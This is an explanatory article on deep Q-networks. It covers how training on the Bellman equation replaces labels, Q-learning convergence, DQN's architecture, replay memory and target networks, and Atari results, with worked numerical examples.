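# Deep Q-networks and training on the Bellman equation: learning from a consistency condition instead of labels

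## What does the Bellman equation give a learner in place of labels?

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play video games from the images on the screen. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2013. It uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and must learn which actions bring the most reward in the long run. In a video game, the reward is the change in score. The network predicts how much score will follow each available move, but nobody supplies correct predictions for it to copy. Training instead adjusts each prediction to match the one the network makes a moment later plus any score gained in between. This requirement is the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

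Supervised learning is the more familiar way to train a network. People label photographs "cat" or "dog", and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels, which stay fixed throughout training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced DQN, pointed out that this method suits games poorly. Most successes of deep learning until then had needed large amounts of hand-labelled data, whereas a game provides only a score, which is often sparse and noisy and may arrive thousands of time steps after the move that earned it.

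It is hard to find anyone who could write the labels. An expert might mark the best move for some screens, but experts disagree, and a network trained on their moves would at best play like them. The label could instead be the value of a screen, meaning the number of points the player will score from then on. That number depends on everything the player does afterwards, so no expert can tell what it is by looking at a half-finished game of Breakout.

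An agent can produce such labels by playing a game to the end, adding up the points, and labeling every earlier screen with the total. This works, and it is the basis of Monte Carlo methods in reinforcement learning. But the agent learns nothing until the game is over, and each total depends on the luck and mistakes of one particular playthrough. If the agent makes a good move and then loses the game through a blunder ten seconds later, the good move gets a bad label. The Bellman equation provides a target after a single step.

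### States, rewards and returns

The theory is simplest when the environment is small enough for its values to fit in a table, so we define the terms for that case. At each step, the agent is in a *state* s and chooses an *action* a. The environment then returns a numerical *reward* r and a new state s′. Both may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Such an environment is called a Markov decision process. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness.

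The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Keeping γ below 1 also keeps the return finite when rewards continue forever. For example, an agent that collects 1 point per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

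The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. Because a need not be the action π would choose, the agent can use action values to compare the actions available in a state. An optimal policy has the highest achievable action values, written Q∗. There may be several optimal policies, but Watkins and Dayan (1992) note in *Q-Learning* that they all share the same Q∗. An agent that had the table of Q∗ could act optimally without looking ahead, by taking the action with the largest entry in each state.

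### Splitting off the first reward

The Bellman equation comes from a small piece of algebra. Take the return and factor γ out of everything after the first term:

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …) = r₁ + γG′

The bracket is itself a return, G′, the one that starts a step later. Now take expectations on both sides. The expected value of G is Q^π(s,a) by definition, and the expected value of G′ is the action value of whatever comes next. So

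Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γQ^π(s′,a′) ]

where E stands for the average over the chances of the environment and a′ is the action that π takes in s′. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. In words, the value of an action equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

The version for optimal play replaces the policy's next action with the best one:

Q∗(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′,a′) ]

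with the maximum running over all actions a′ available in s′. The reasoning, as Mnih and colleagues put it, is that if the agent already knew the optimal values at the next step, the best it could do would be to pick the largest. No policy appears in this equation, because the values themselves determine what to do.

An example with two states shows the equation at work. From state A there is one action, which leads to state B with reward 0. From B there is one action, which ends the episode with reward 1. Let γ be 0.9. Nothing follows the end, so the value there is 0, and

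Q(B) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Q(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Nobody ever labelled A, and the step out of A paid nothing. Its value follows from B's.

The two equations give different values for A if B has a second action that ends the episode with reward 0. Under a policy that chooses between B's actions by tossing a fair coin, the expected reward at B is 0.5, so A is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The optimality equation uses the better action at B, so A is still worth 0.9. Both values are correct, since 0.45 is the value of A under the coin-toss policy and 0.9 is its value under the best policy.

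Two facts from outside the learner's own predictions determine the values in the example: the observed reward of 1 and the zero after the end. If the zero were mistakenly replaced with 5, the equations would be just as easy to satisfy, but the resulting values, Q(B) = 5.5 and Q(A) = 4.95, would be wrong. The zero follows from treating the end as a state that leads only back to itself and gives no reward. Its value x must then satisfy x = 0.9x, so x = 0. (With γ = 1 the condition would be x = x, which any number satisfies.) The reward and the fact that the episode is over are both *outside signals*, information that the learner cannot alter by changing its predictions. Everything else in the equation is the learner's own estimates, compared with one another.

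### Why only one table of values fits

For a finite world, the Bellman equation is a system of simultaneous equations, with one equation and one unknown for each state and action. It looks circular because Q appears on both sides. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a single solution, but the behavior of an operation based on the equation does. This operation, T, takes any table of guesses for Q, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, and writes the results into a new table. A table solves the Bellman equation exactly when T leaves it unchanged.

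If the largest gap between two different tables at any state and action is d, applying T to both produces new tables whose largest gap is at most γd. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when one new table is subtracted from the other. Each entry of the difference is then γ times an average of gaps between the old tables, and an average can't exceed its largest term. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this contraction property fundamental, and it holds for both the fixed-policy and the optimality versions of T.

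*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the optimality version contains a maximum, which makes it neither linear nor differentiable, so the matrix algebra used for a fixed policy does not apply. However, if two lists of numbers differ by at most d at every position, their largest entries also differ by at most d, even if those entries sit at different positions. Taking the maximum therefore cannot widen the largest gap between two sets of value estimates, and the gap after an update is still at most γ times the gap before it.

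The equation has at most one solution. Suppose two tables both solve it and the largest gap between them is d. Applying T leaves both tables unchanged, so the largest gap is still d. But it must also be at most γd, and since γ is below 1, d must be 0 and the two tables are the same.

To guarantee that a solution exists, the set of tables must also contain the limit that the shrinking process approaches. The *Survey* gives an example where this fails, which is repeatedly halving a number in the set of numbers greater than 0 and up to 1. Each halving brings any two numbers closer together, but the sequence approaches 0, which is not in the set. Tables of real numbers do include such limits. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) applies Banach's fixed-point theorem to both versions of the equation to show that each has exactly one solution, and that repeatedly applying T converges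 to it from any starting table.

The argument also bounds the speed of convergence. For any table of guesses, each application of the update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, cutting that error to a tenth takes at most 22 applications. At γ = 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, the bound rises to 230.

The bound applies to the largest error, so individual entries can get worse along the way. In the example, with one action in each state, the starting values might be Q(A) = 0.9, which happens to be correct, and Q(B) = −20. One application of T gives Q(B) = 1 and Q(A) = 0.9 × (−20) = −18. The error at A has grown from 0 to 18.9, but the largest error has fallen from 21 to 18.9, exactly the factor of 0.9 given by the bound. The next application makes both values correct.

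This guarantee applies only if the table satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action, not just at those the agent has visited.

### Learning the values from experience

Applying T requires the probability of each next state and the expected reward for every action, which a player seldom knows. In *Turing Award 2025*, a web page on the history of the field, Christopher Watkins recalls meeting this obstacle in the late 1980s. While working at Philips Research Labs in Surrey, Watkins found a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in the company library. The book explained how to calculate optimal policies, but it assumed that the whole decision process was known. Watkins wondered whether a small animal living inside such a process, seeing one state at a time, could learn an optimal policy, and how much it would have to remember.

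The simplest answer Watkins found was Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, it changes a single entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the quantity in square brackets. That quantity is the right-hand side of the optimality equation, with one observed reward and next state replacing the average over all possible ones, and the agent's current table replacing Q∗. It is called a *bootstrapped target* because it is computed partly from the learner's own estimates.

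Here is the two-state example again, with α = 0.5 and both entries starting at 0:

| Episode | Target for A | Q(A) after | Target for B | Q(B) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 1 | 0.938 |

The target for B is always 1. It is the observed reward plus zero for what follows the end, with no estimate involved, so at the last step the agent is in effect doing supervised learning with a real label. The target for A depends on the estimate Q(B), so it starts out wrong and moves toward 0.9 as Q(B) improves. Mnih and colleagues draw the same contrast between their network, whose targets depend on its own weights, and supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before training starts.

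A moving target can be more accurate than a label obtained by waiting for the return, though it is sometimes worse, because any error in Q(B) passes directly into Q(A). Suppose B gives a reward of 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, and the agent has visited B hundreds of times by other routes before it first arrives there from A. If B gives no reward on that visit, the return from A is 0, and a label made from it would put A's value at 0. The bootstrapped target draws on what the agent has already learned about B, so it is about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is the true value of A.

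Because the update takes a maximum, it uses the best table entry for s′ even if the agent took a different action there, perhaps a random one to explore. Q-learning therefore learns about the optimal policy from data that a more random policy produced, which researchers call *off-policy learning*.

Watkins and Dayan proved that the values in the table converge to Q∗ with probability 1 under certain conditions. The states and actions must be finite, the rewards bounded, and γ below 1. The values must be stored in a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as with rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets the entry move as far as it needs to from a bad starting guess, and the finite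 sum of squares ensures that the jitter from random rewards eventually dies away. A constant rate like the 0.5 in the table violates the condition on squares, which does no harm there only because nothing in that example is random.

Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every action in every state infinitely often is a strong requirement, but reply that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less under the theorem's random conditions. An action the agent has stopped trying might be the best one. The update rule doesn't ensure that the agent keeps trying every action, and Watkins now describes reinforcement learning as half an algorithm, with the control of exploration as the other half.

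Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. The bottom card holds the initial guesses, and each card above it records one step of experience (state, action, reward, next state), in order. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top, discarding cards, until one matches s and a, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate used at that step. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, with only the cards underneath still in play. On tails, the player keeps searching down the stack. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table after n steps holds *exactly* the optimal values of the game built from those n steps. As the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real ones too.

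They also sketch an extension to γ = 1 for worlds where the agent is certain to reach a final state eventually. This certainty replaces discounting in keeping the returns finite and the far future negligible.

The convergence of Q-learning is well established for values stored in a look-up table. Watkins's first proof sketch, in his 1989 doctoral thesis, did not establish convergence with probability 1. Peter Dayan pointed this out, and the 1992 paper corrected it. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. But Watkins had already shown in the thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, and a neural network is one of those ways.

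### Bellman error and value error

During learning the table satisfies the Bellman equation only roughly, and there are two different things one might mean by how wrong it is. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, set them side by side for a fixed policy. The *Bellman error* of an estimate Q is the difference between the two sides of the equation:

Q(s,a) − E[ r + γQ(s′,a′) ]

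The *value error* is the difference between the estimate and the truth:

Q(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)

The value error is what matters to anyone who wants to use the predictions, but a learner can compute only the Bellman error from data. The Bellman error depends on the learner's own estimates and the rewards and next states it observes. The value error depends on Q^π, which the learner is still trying to find. A researcher with a simulator can sometimes estimate Q^π by playing the policy out many times from the same state and averaging the returns, but this is an external check on the learner and requires a great deal of play.

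The Bellman error contains an average over possible outcomes, but one step of experience shows only one of them. From that step, the agent can compute the *temporal-difference error*, which replaces the average with the observed reward and next state. Its expected value is the Bellman error, and the two are identical when neither the environment nor the policy is random.

By the uniqueness argument, the Bellman error is zero at every state and action exactly when the value error is. This equivalence justifies training on the Bellman error, which the learner can compute, in the hope of reducing the value error, which it can't. The equivalence holds only for the whole table, so a single entry can have zero Bellman error and still be wrong. In the two-state example, with one action in each state, set Q(B) = 2 and Q(A) = 1.8. The Bellman error at A is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, although the estimate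 for A is twice the true value. The Bellman error is nonzero only at B, where the estimate is 2 but the observed reward is 1.

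## How does a deep Q-network train on that equation from raw images?

Q-learning keeps a table entry for every state and action, and no computer could hold such a table for a video game. DeepMind's test games ran on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console with only 128 bytes of working memory (Parr, *DQN and Atari Games (Intro to Deep RL)*, 2025). Even that little memory can be in about 10³⁰⁸ different states. An agent would also rarely return to exactly the same state, so most entries would keep their starting guesses.

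A deep Q-network computes action values instead of looking them up in a table. Its outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ, and every weight affects the values of many screens. Training on one screen therefore changes the predictions for similar screens, including ones the agent has never seen. This generalization makes the method usable, but the convergence proof for tables no longer applies.

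In 1992, a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon with a neural network and reached the level of the best human players. Parr recalls that for the next 20 years, attempts to repeat this success on other problems often produced bad policies or weights that grew to infinity, and most of the field turned to simpler linear functions of hand-picked features. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that many people believed neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games.

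Mnih and colleagues published the first version of DQN in 2013. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a larger network with a more stable training procedure in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The details below come from the 2015 version except where the two differ.

### From the screen to a value for each action

The console produces 60 color frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. For each pixel, the program takes the higher of its values in the current and previous frames. Some games drew certain objects only on every other frame, and this step stops them from flickering. The program then keeps only the brightness, shrinks the frame to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the four most recent processed frames into one input.

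The network takes a stack of pictures because a single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The Bellman equation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and one picture does not. In their theory, Mnih and colleagues treat the whole history of screens and actions as the state. But this kind of network needs an input of fixed length, so in practice they use only the last four pictures, though three or five also worked. The input leaves out anything that disappeared from view earlier, so two different situations can produce identical inputs.

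The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the program repeats that action in between. This gives 15 decisions a second, and the four stacked pictures span a fifth of a second. In 2013 the lasers in Space Invaders blinked in step with the skipping and vanished from the input, so the researchers used every third frame for that game. The 2015 version, which combines neighboring frames, uses every fourth frame for all games.

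The stack then passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it anywhere else, so the network does not have to learn to detect a ball separately in each part of the screen. After each hidden layer, a rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero.

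| Layer | Operation | Size of output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey pictures | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 positions at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 position at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each connected to all 3,136 numbers above | 512 |
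| Output | One unit per action | 4 to 18 |

With 18 actions, this network has about 1.7 million weights, 1.6 million of them in the fully connected layer. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and 256 fully connected units instead of 512.

Each output is the network's estimate of Q(s,a) for one action, so a single run gives all the values the algorithm needs when it takes a maximum. Some earlier designs used the action as an input along with the image, which required running the network once per action to compare the actions.

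The program assigns each output to a joystick movement, but the network isn't given this assignment. For example, the third output comes to estimate the value of moving left because the program moves left whenever it selects that output, then trains that output on what followed.

### Playing, and storing what happened

The network starts with random weights, so its initial ranking of the actions is meaningless. The agent follows an *ε-greedy* policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the largest output. ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stays there. Random actions provide some of the variety that Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires, though no agent can try every action in every state of an Atari game even once.

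After each action, the program stores the stack of pictures before the action, the action, the reward, the stack afterwards, and whether the episode ended. In games with a life counter, training treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode. The stored reward is +1 for any gain in score, −1 for any loss and 0 otherwise. This clipping makes it possible to use the same learning rate for games with very different scoring, but it discards the size of each reward.

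The program stores these records in a *replay memory* that holds the most recent million frames. It trains the network on a *minibatch* of 32 records drawn at random from this memory, rather than on the latest step. According to CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)*, the documentation of an open-source reimplementation, training in the 2015 experiments began only after 50,000 steps had accumulated.

The network trains on randomly drawn steps because consecutive steps show nearly the same screen. At 15 decisions a second, 32 steps in a row cover about two seconds of play. Training on them in order would pull the shared weights towards that one situation and could make the predictions for others worse. A table does not have this problem because updating some entries leaves the others unchanged.

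Replay also weakens a feedback loop between the policy and the data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so its new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, the data shifts to the right side, and this feedback can make the weights get stuck or diverge. A large memory mixes data from many past policies, so the training data changes slowly even if the policy changes fast. The network can also train on each record many times, which makes better use of the same amount of play.

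The word "frame" is ambiguous in these papers. The 2015 paper reports training for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, but at 60 frames a second, 50 million frames would last less than ten days. According to CleanRL, which checked the original code, the 50 million are decisions, each covering four frames of the game, for a total of 200 million game frames. By the same count, the memory of a million frames holds about 18 hours of play.

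A record from hours ago is still useful, even though it came from a worse policy. The reward and the next screen record how the game responded to an action, which remains true when the policy changes. The memory doesn't store training targets, because they would become outdated. The program computes a new target each time it draws a record. Learning from old policies' data requires an off-policy method, which is why Mnih and colleagues paired replay with Q-learning.

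### One update with numbers

For a record with reward r and next stack s′, the target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻)

where γ is 0.99 and θ⁻ stands for the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the network. If the episode ended at that step, the target is just r. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the current network's prediction for the action the agent actually took:

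(y − Q(s,a; θ))²

Pong is a convenient example because its values are easy to read. The 2015 paper describes one rally in which every action has a value of about 0.7 while the ball is still far away. As the ball gets close, the value of "up" stays high and the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would make the agent miss the ball and lose a point. The example here uses invented numbers of similar size. In it, the agent moved up and the reward was 0.

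| | Stay | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current network, stored screen | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Target network, next screen | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.90 |

The largest value on the next screen is 0.80, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The prediction for "up" is 0.50, so the error is 0.792 − 0.50 = 0.292. The network has undervalued the move, so the update should raise its value.

To do this, the algorithm computes how sensitive the prediction Q(s,up) is to each weight, and changes the weight by the learning rate times the error times that sensitivity. (The factor of 2 from differentiating a square is absorbed into the learning rate.) For a weight that connects one of the 512 units to the "up" output, the sensitivity equals the unit's activity. If that activity is 2, then with the learning rate of 0.00025 that CleanRL lists for the 2015 experiments, the weight rises by 0.00025 × 0.292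 × 2, or about 0.00015.

Each change is tiny, but their effects add up. If the squares of the 512 activities sum to 100, the changes in the last layer alone raise the prediction by 0.00025 × 0.292 × 100 = 0.0073, from 0.50 to about 0.507. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent on a single record. DQN averages over the 32 records in the minibatch and uses an optimizer called RMSProp, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the real steps differ in size from the ones calculated here.

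The outputs for "stay" and "down" have no error of their own, because the record doesn't show what would have followed those actions. They still shift a little, since all three outputs share the earlier layers.

The calculation treats the target, 0.792, as a constant, so it leaves out how changing the weights might lower the target toward the prediction. Researchers call this a *semi-gradient update* because it follows the slope of the error through the prediction but not through the target.

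If the opponent had missed the ball on this step, the reward would have been 1 and the target 1.792, giving an error of 1.292, which DQN would clip to 1. Clipping errors to the range from −1 to 1 amounts to using a squared loss for small errors and an absolute-value loss for large ones, so it limits how much a single record with a large error can change the weights. Mnih and colleagues found that the clipping made training more stable.

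When the reward is 0, as in the original example, all of the 0.792 comes from an earlier version of the network. The only information from the game in this update is that no point was scored and that this screen came next. Most steps in most games also have a reward of 0, so points enter the training only through the few records with a nonzero reward.

### The moving target

The target for the Pong record can change during training, unlike the label on a photograph. If the program draws the record again later, when a newer target network's value for the best next action is 0.90, the target will be 0.891.

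Similar screens make this worse. Successive stacks share three of their four pictures, so an update that raises the value of the first will often raise the value of the second, which the target depends on. Suppose that DQN computed its targets with the current network, and that raising Q(s,up) by 0.007 also raised the best value on the next screen by 0.007. The target would rise from 0.792 to about 0.799, leaving the gap between prediction and target almost unchanged. If the next screen's value rose more than the first one's, the gap would grow. This feedback can make the values oscillate or diverge. A table doesn't have this problem, because changing one entry leaves the next state's entry unchanged.

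The 2015 version uses a target network to keep each update from immediately changing the targets. According to CleanRL's account of the settings, the program copies the current weights into the target network every 10,000 updates and keeps that copy fixed until the next one. Between copies, training amounts to ordinary supervised learning on labels from a frozen network. Each such period does roughly what one application of the operation T does to a table, moving the values towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The match is approximate because the network trains on only a sample of the states, fits them imperfectly and stops before it has finished fitting.

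The 2013 version had no separate target network. Its printed algorithm computes each target from the latest weights but still treats the target as a constant during the update. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their seven games, so a target network cannot be strictly necessary for stable training.

The delay between copies slows learning because new information reaches the targets only at the next copy. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Making the interval between copies ten times longer lowered DQN's average performance during training from 0.292 to 0.226 on a normalized scale. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced an agent called MEME, which computes targets from the current network and uses a "trust region" to limit how far the values may move. Going back to the target network and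 dropping the trust region hurt MEME more than any other change in the comparison. Since that test changed two things at once, it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from the delay.

### What the 2013 and 2015 experiments found

The first experiments used seven games and 10 million frames of training per game. Each game had its own network, but all the networks had the same design and settings, except for the frame skipping in Space Invaders. The scores in the table are averages, except the human ones, which are an expert player's median scores after about two hours of practice on each game. "Best linear method" is the better of two earlier reinforcement-learning programs that used hand-designed features.

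| Game | Random play | Best linear method | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the linear methods on every game and the human on three. Mnih and colleagues claim the best result on six of the seven games. The exception is Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method scored 1,720 in its best episode and DQN scored 1,075 in its best. The human scored far higher than DQN on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which the researchers attribute to how long a good strategy takes to produce results in those games.

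They also needed a way to tell whether training was working. Average scores fluctuated from one test to the next because a small change in the weights can lead the agent to very different parts of a game. So they collected a fixed set of screens before training and tracked the network's highest predicted value for each screen, averaged over the set. That average rose smoothly, which is good evidence that the values did not diverge but weak evidence that they were correct, because the average was computed entirely from the network's own predictions.

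A plot from Seaquest shows more of what the network had learned. The predicted value jumps when an enemy appears, peaks as the agent's torpedo is about to hit, and falls back once the enemy is gone. The prediction rises before the agent scores, as an estimate of future reward should.

The 2015 experiments covered 49 games, with five times as much training on each, and DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 of them. The researchers chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and applied them unchanged to the other 44. This makes the breadth of the results more convincing than if they had tuned each game separately.

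For the comparison with people, the paper rescales each score so that random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN scored above 75%, the paper's threshold for performance comparable to a human's, on 29 games. The human tester had practiced each game for around two hours and played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes, without sound. DQN played 30 episodes under the same time limit, choosing a random action 5% of the time. "Human-level" therefore means that DQN, after 38 days of play per game, scored close to one skilled person who had practiced briefly. Scores also varied widely between games, from many times the tester's score on Video Pinball to essentially nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

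### Switching replay and the target network off

To find out how much the two additions mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five games with each of them on or off. Parr's lecture slides give the scores in rounded form:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
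| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay made a larger difference than the target network. Removing replay from the full agent lowered its score by 62% to 97%, depending on the game. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) describe this as a severe deterioration in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own summary of the work. Removing the target network lowered the score by 17% on Enduro, about a quarter on Breakout and Space Invaders, and 72% on Seaquest. Seaquest was the only game in which the target network alone scored higher than replay alone, and the agent with both scored far higher there than with either one.

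These runs lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of the main experiment, so they show how fast each variant learned early on but not how well it would eventually have played. The researchers tested each agent every 250,000 frames and reported its highest average score, which favors variants that peak and then collapse. They tried three learning rates for every combination, so the weaker variants had some chance of getting a suitable one. But three of the five games were also among those used to choose the full agent's settings. The effects on Breakout and Enduro are so large that replay's advantage is very unlikely to be an artifact. Finer differences, such as the order of the two middle columns on Seaquest, are less reliable.

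In another comparison, the researchers kept both additions but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, and performance fell. The network needed to extract useful features from the images as well as train stably.

### What later agents have kept

DQN's scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, after far more training than DQN had. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes BTR, an agent designed to get strong results on a desktop computer, and compares it with DQN and with Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined six improvements to DQN. After 200 million frames, DQN scores 0.77, Rainbow 1.85 and BTR 7.36, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and the human benchmark is 1.

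BTR still stores transitions in a replay memory and trains on a target from a target network. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) extended it with a network that summarizes 160 past observations, a far longer memory than four stacked pictures. The extension raised the average by 35.6%. On Seaquest, both versions of BTR score above 250,000, compared with about 2,400 for DQN in the paper's comparison and about 42,000 for the human benchmark.

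Progress has been slower on the hardest games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten games chosen for their difficulty. Wayfarer learns sequences of behavior, such as crossing a room, and can select one as if it were a single action. Its median score is 0.69 on the human scale, and none of the agents in the comparison gets a positive score in Pitfall!. Wayfarer keeps Q-learning, replay, the target network and the stacked frames. It replaces reward clipping with a formula that compresses large values without discarding their size, and it explores by adding noise inside the network instead of using ε-greedy.

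Other agents drop parts of this method. MEME takes its targets from the current network, and *streaming* agents learn without a replay memory, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Parr names PPO, which trains a policy directly alongside a value estimate, as the most popular method outside Atari in late 2025, but Clark and colleagues find that it consistently falls short of the best replay-based agents. Parr also notes that DQN has no guarantee of stability or performance, and a decade of higher scores has not changed that.

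## How does a rare reward come to guide earlier decisions, and is the result planning?

Most of the records a DQN trains on have a reward of 0, but some of the moves in them made a later point possible. Training on the Bellman equation gives those moves credit by carrying value backwards from the move that scored to the move before it, then to the one before that. The process is easiest to follow in a table.

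### Five steps along a corridor

An agent stands at one end of a corridor and must step forward five times to reach the exit. The first four steps give no reward, and the fifth gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All five action values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value with its target. The agent updates each value immediately after taking the step.

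In the first episode, the first four updates change nothing, because each target is 0 + 0.9 × 0. Only the fifth step gets a new value, 1. In the second episode, the fourth step gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The third step still gets nothing, because the agent updated it a moment earlier, when the fourth step's value was 0. Knowledge of the reward moves back one step per episode:

| After episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
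|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row is correct, and further play does not change it. The first step is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 because the reward arrives four steps later.

The last four episodes gave the agent no new information about the corridor. It could have stored the first episode and replayed it in reverse. It would then set the fifth step's value to 1 before updating the fourth, and the fourth's to 0.9 before updating the third, so a single pass of five updates would produce the whole bottom row.

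DQN replays its records in random order. To value the first step, it has to draw step 5, then later step 4, and so on down to step 1. With only these five records in memory, each of these draws takes five tries on average, so the whole process takes an average of 25 updates. Learning in the order of play takes only 21, but the agent has to play five episodes instead of one.

In *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, Lee, Choi and Chung (2018) work through a similar case with four states, in which the agent doubles back once before reaching the goal. Five updates in reverse order are enough to find the best policy, while random order needs more than 40 to find it with near certainty. They then had DQN draw whole episodes from memory and compute the targets from the end backwards. Over 49 Atari games, this method needed 10 million frames of play to match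 the average human-normalized score that DQN reached after 200 million. The slow backward spread of reward therefore seems to account for much of DQN's need for data.

### What the image network adds

The network uses the same weights for every screen, so a value learned on one screen also affects its estimates for screens that look similar. This can speed up learning but also spread mistakes.

Suppose the five steps of the corridor are similar pictures, and every change to one step's value changes its neighbors' values by half as much. When training raises step 5 from 0 to 1, step 4 rises to 0.5 before the agent has trained on it. The next update raises step 4 from 0.5 to 0.9 and also pushes step 5 up to 1.2, above the largest possible return of 1. After one reverse pass, the values from first to last are 0.66, 0.95, 1.02, 1.21 and 1.20, and three of them exceed that limit.

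A second pass brings every value to within about 0.1 of the truth, because training on the observed reward of 1 brings the value of step 5 back down, and the other values then fall too. This correction requires the agent to train on the same steps again. If a dead end elsewhere looks like the exit, the network gives it part of the exit's value, and the steps leading to it also gain value. The mistake lasts until the agent walks into the dead end and trains on what happens there.

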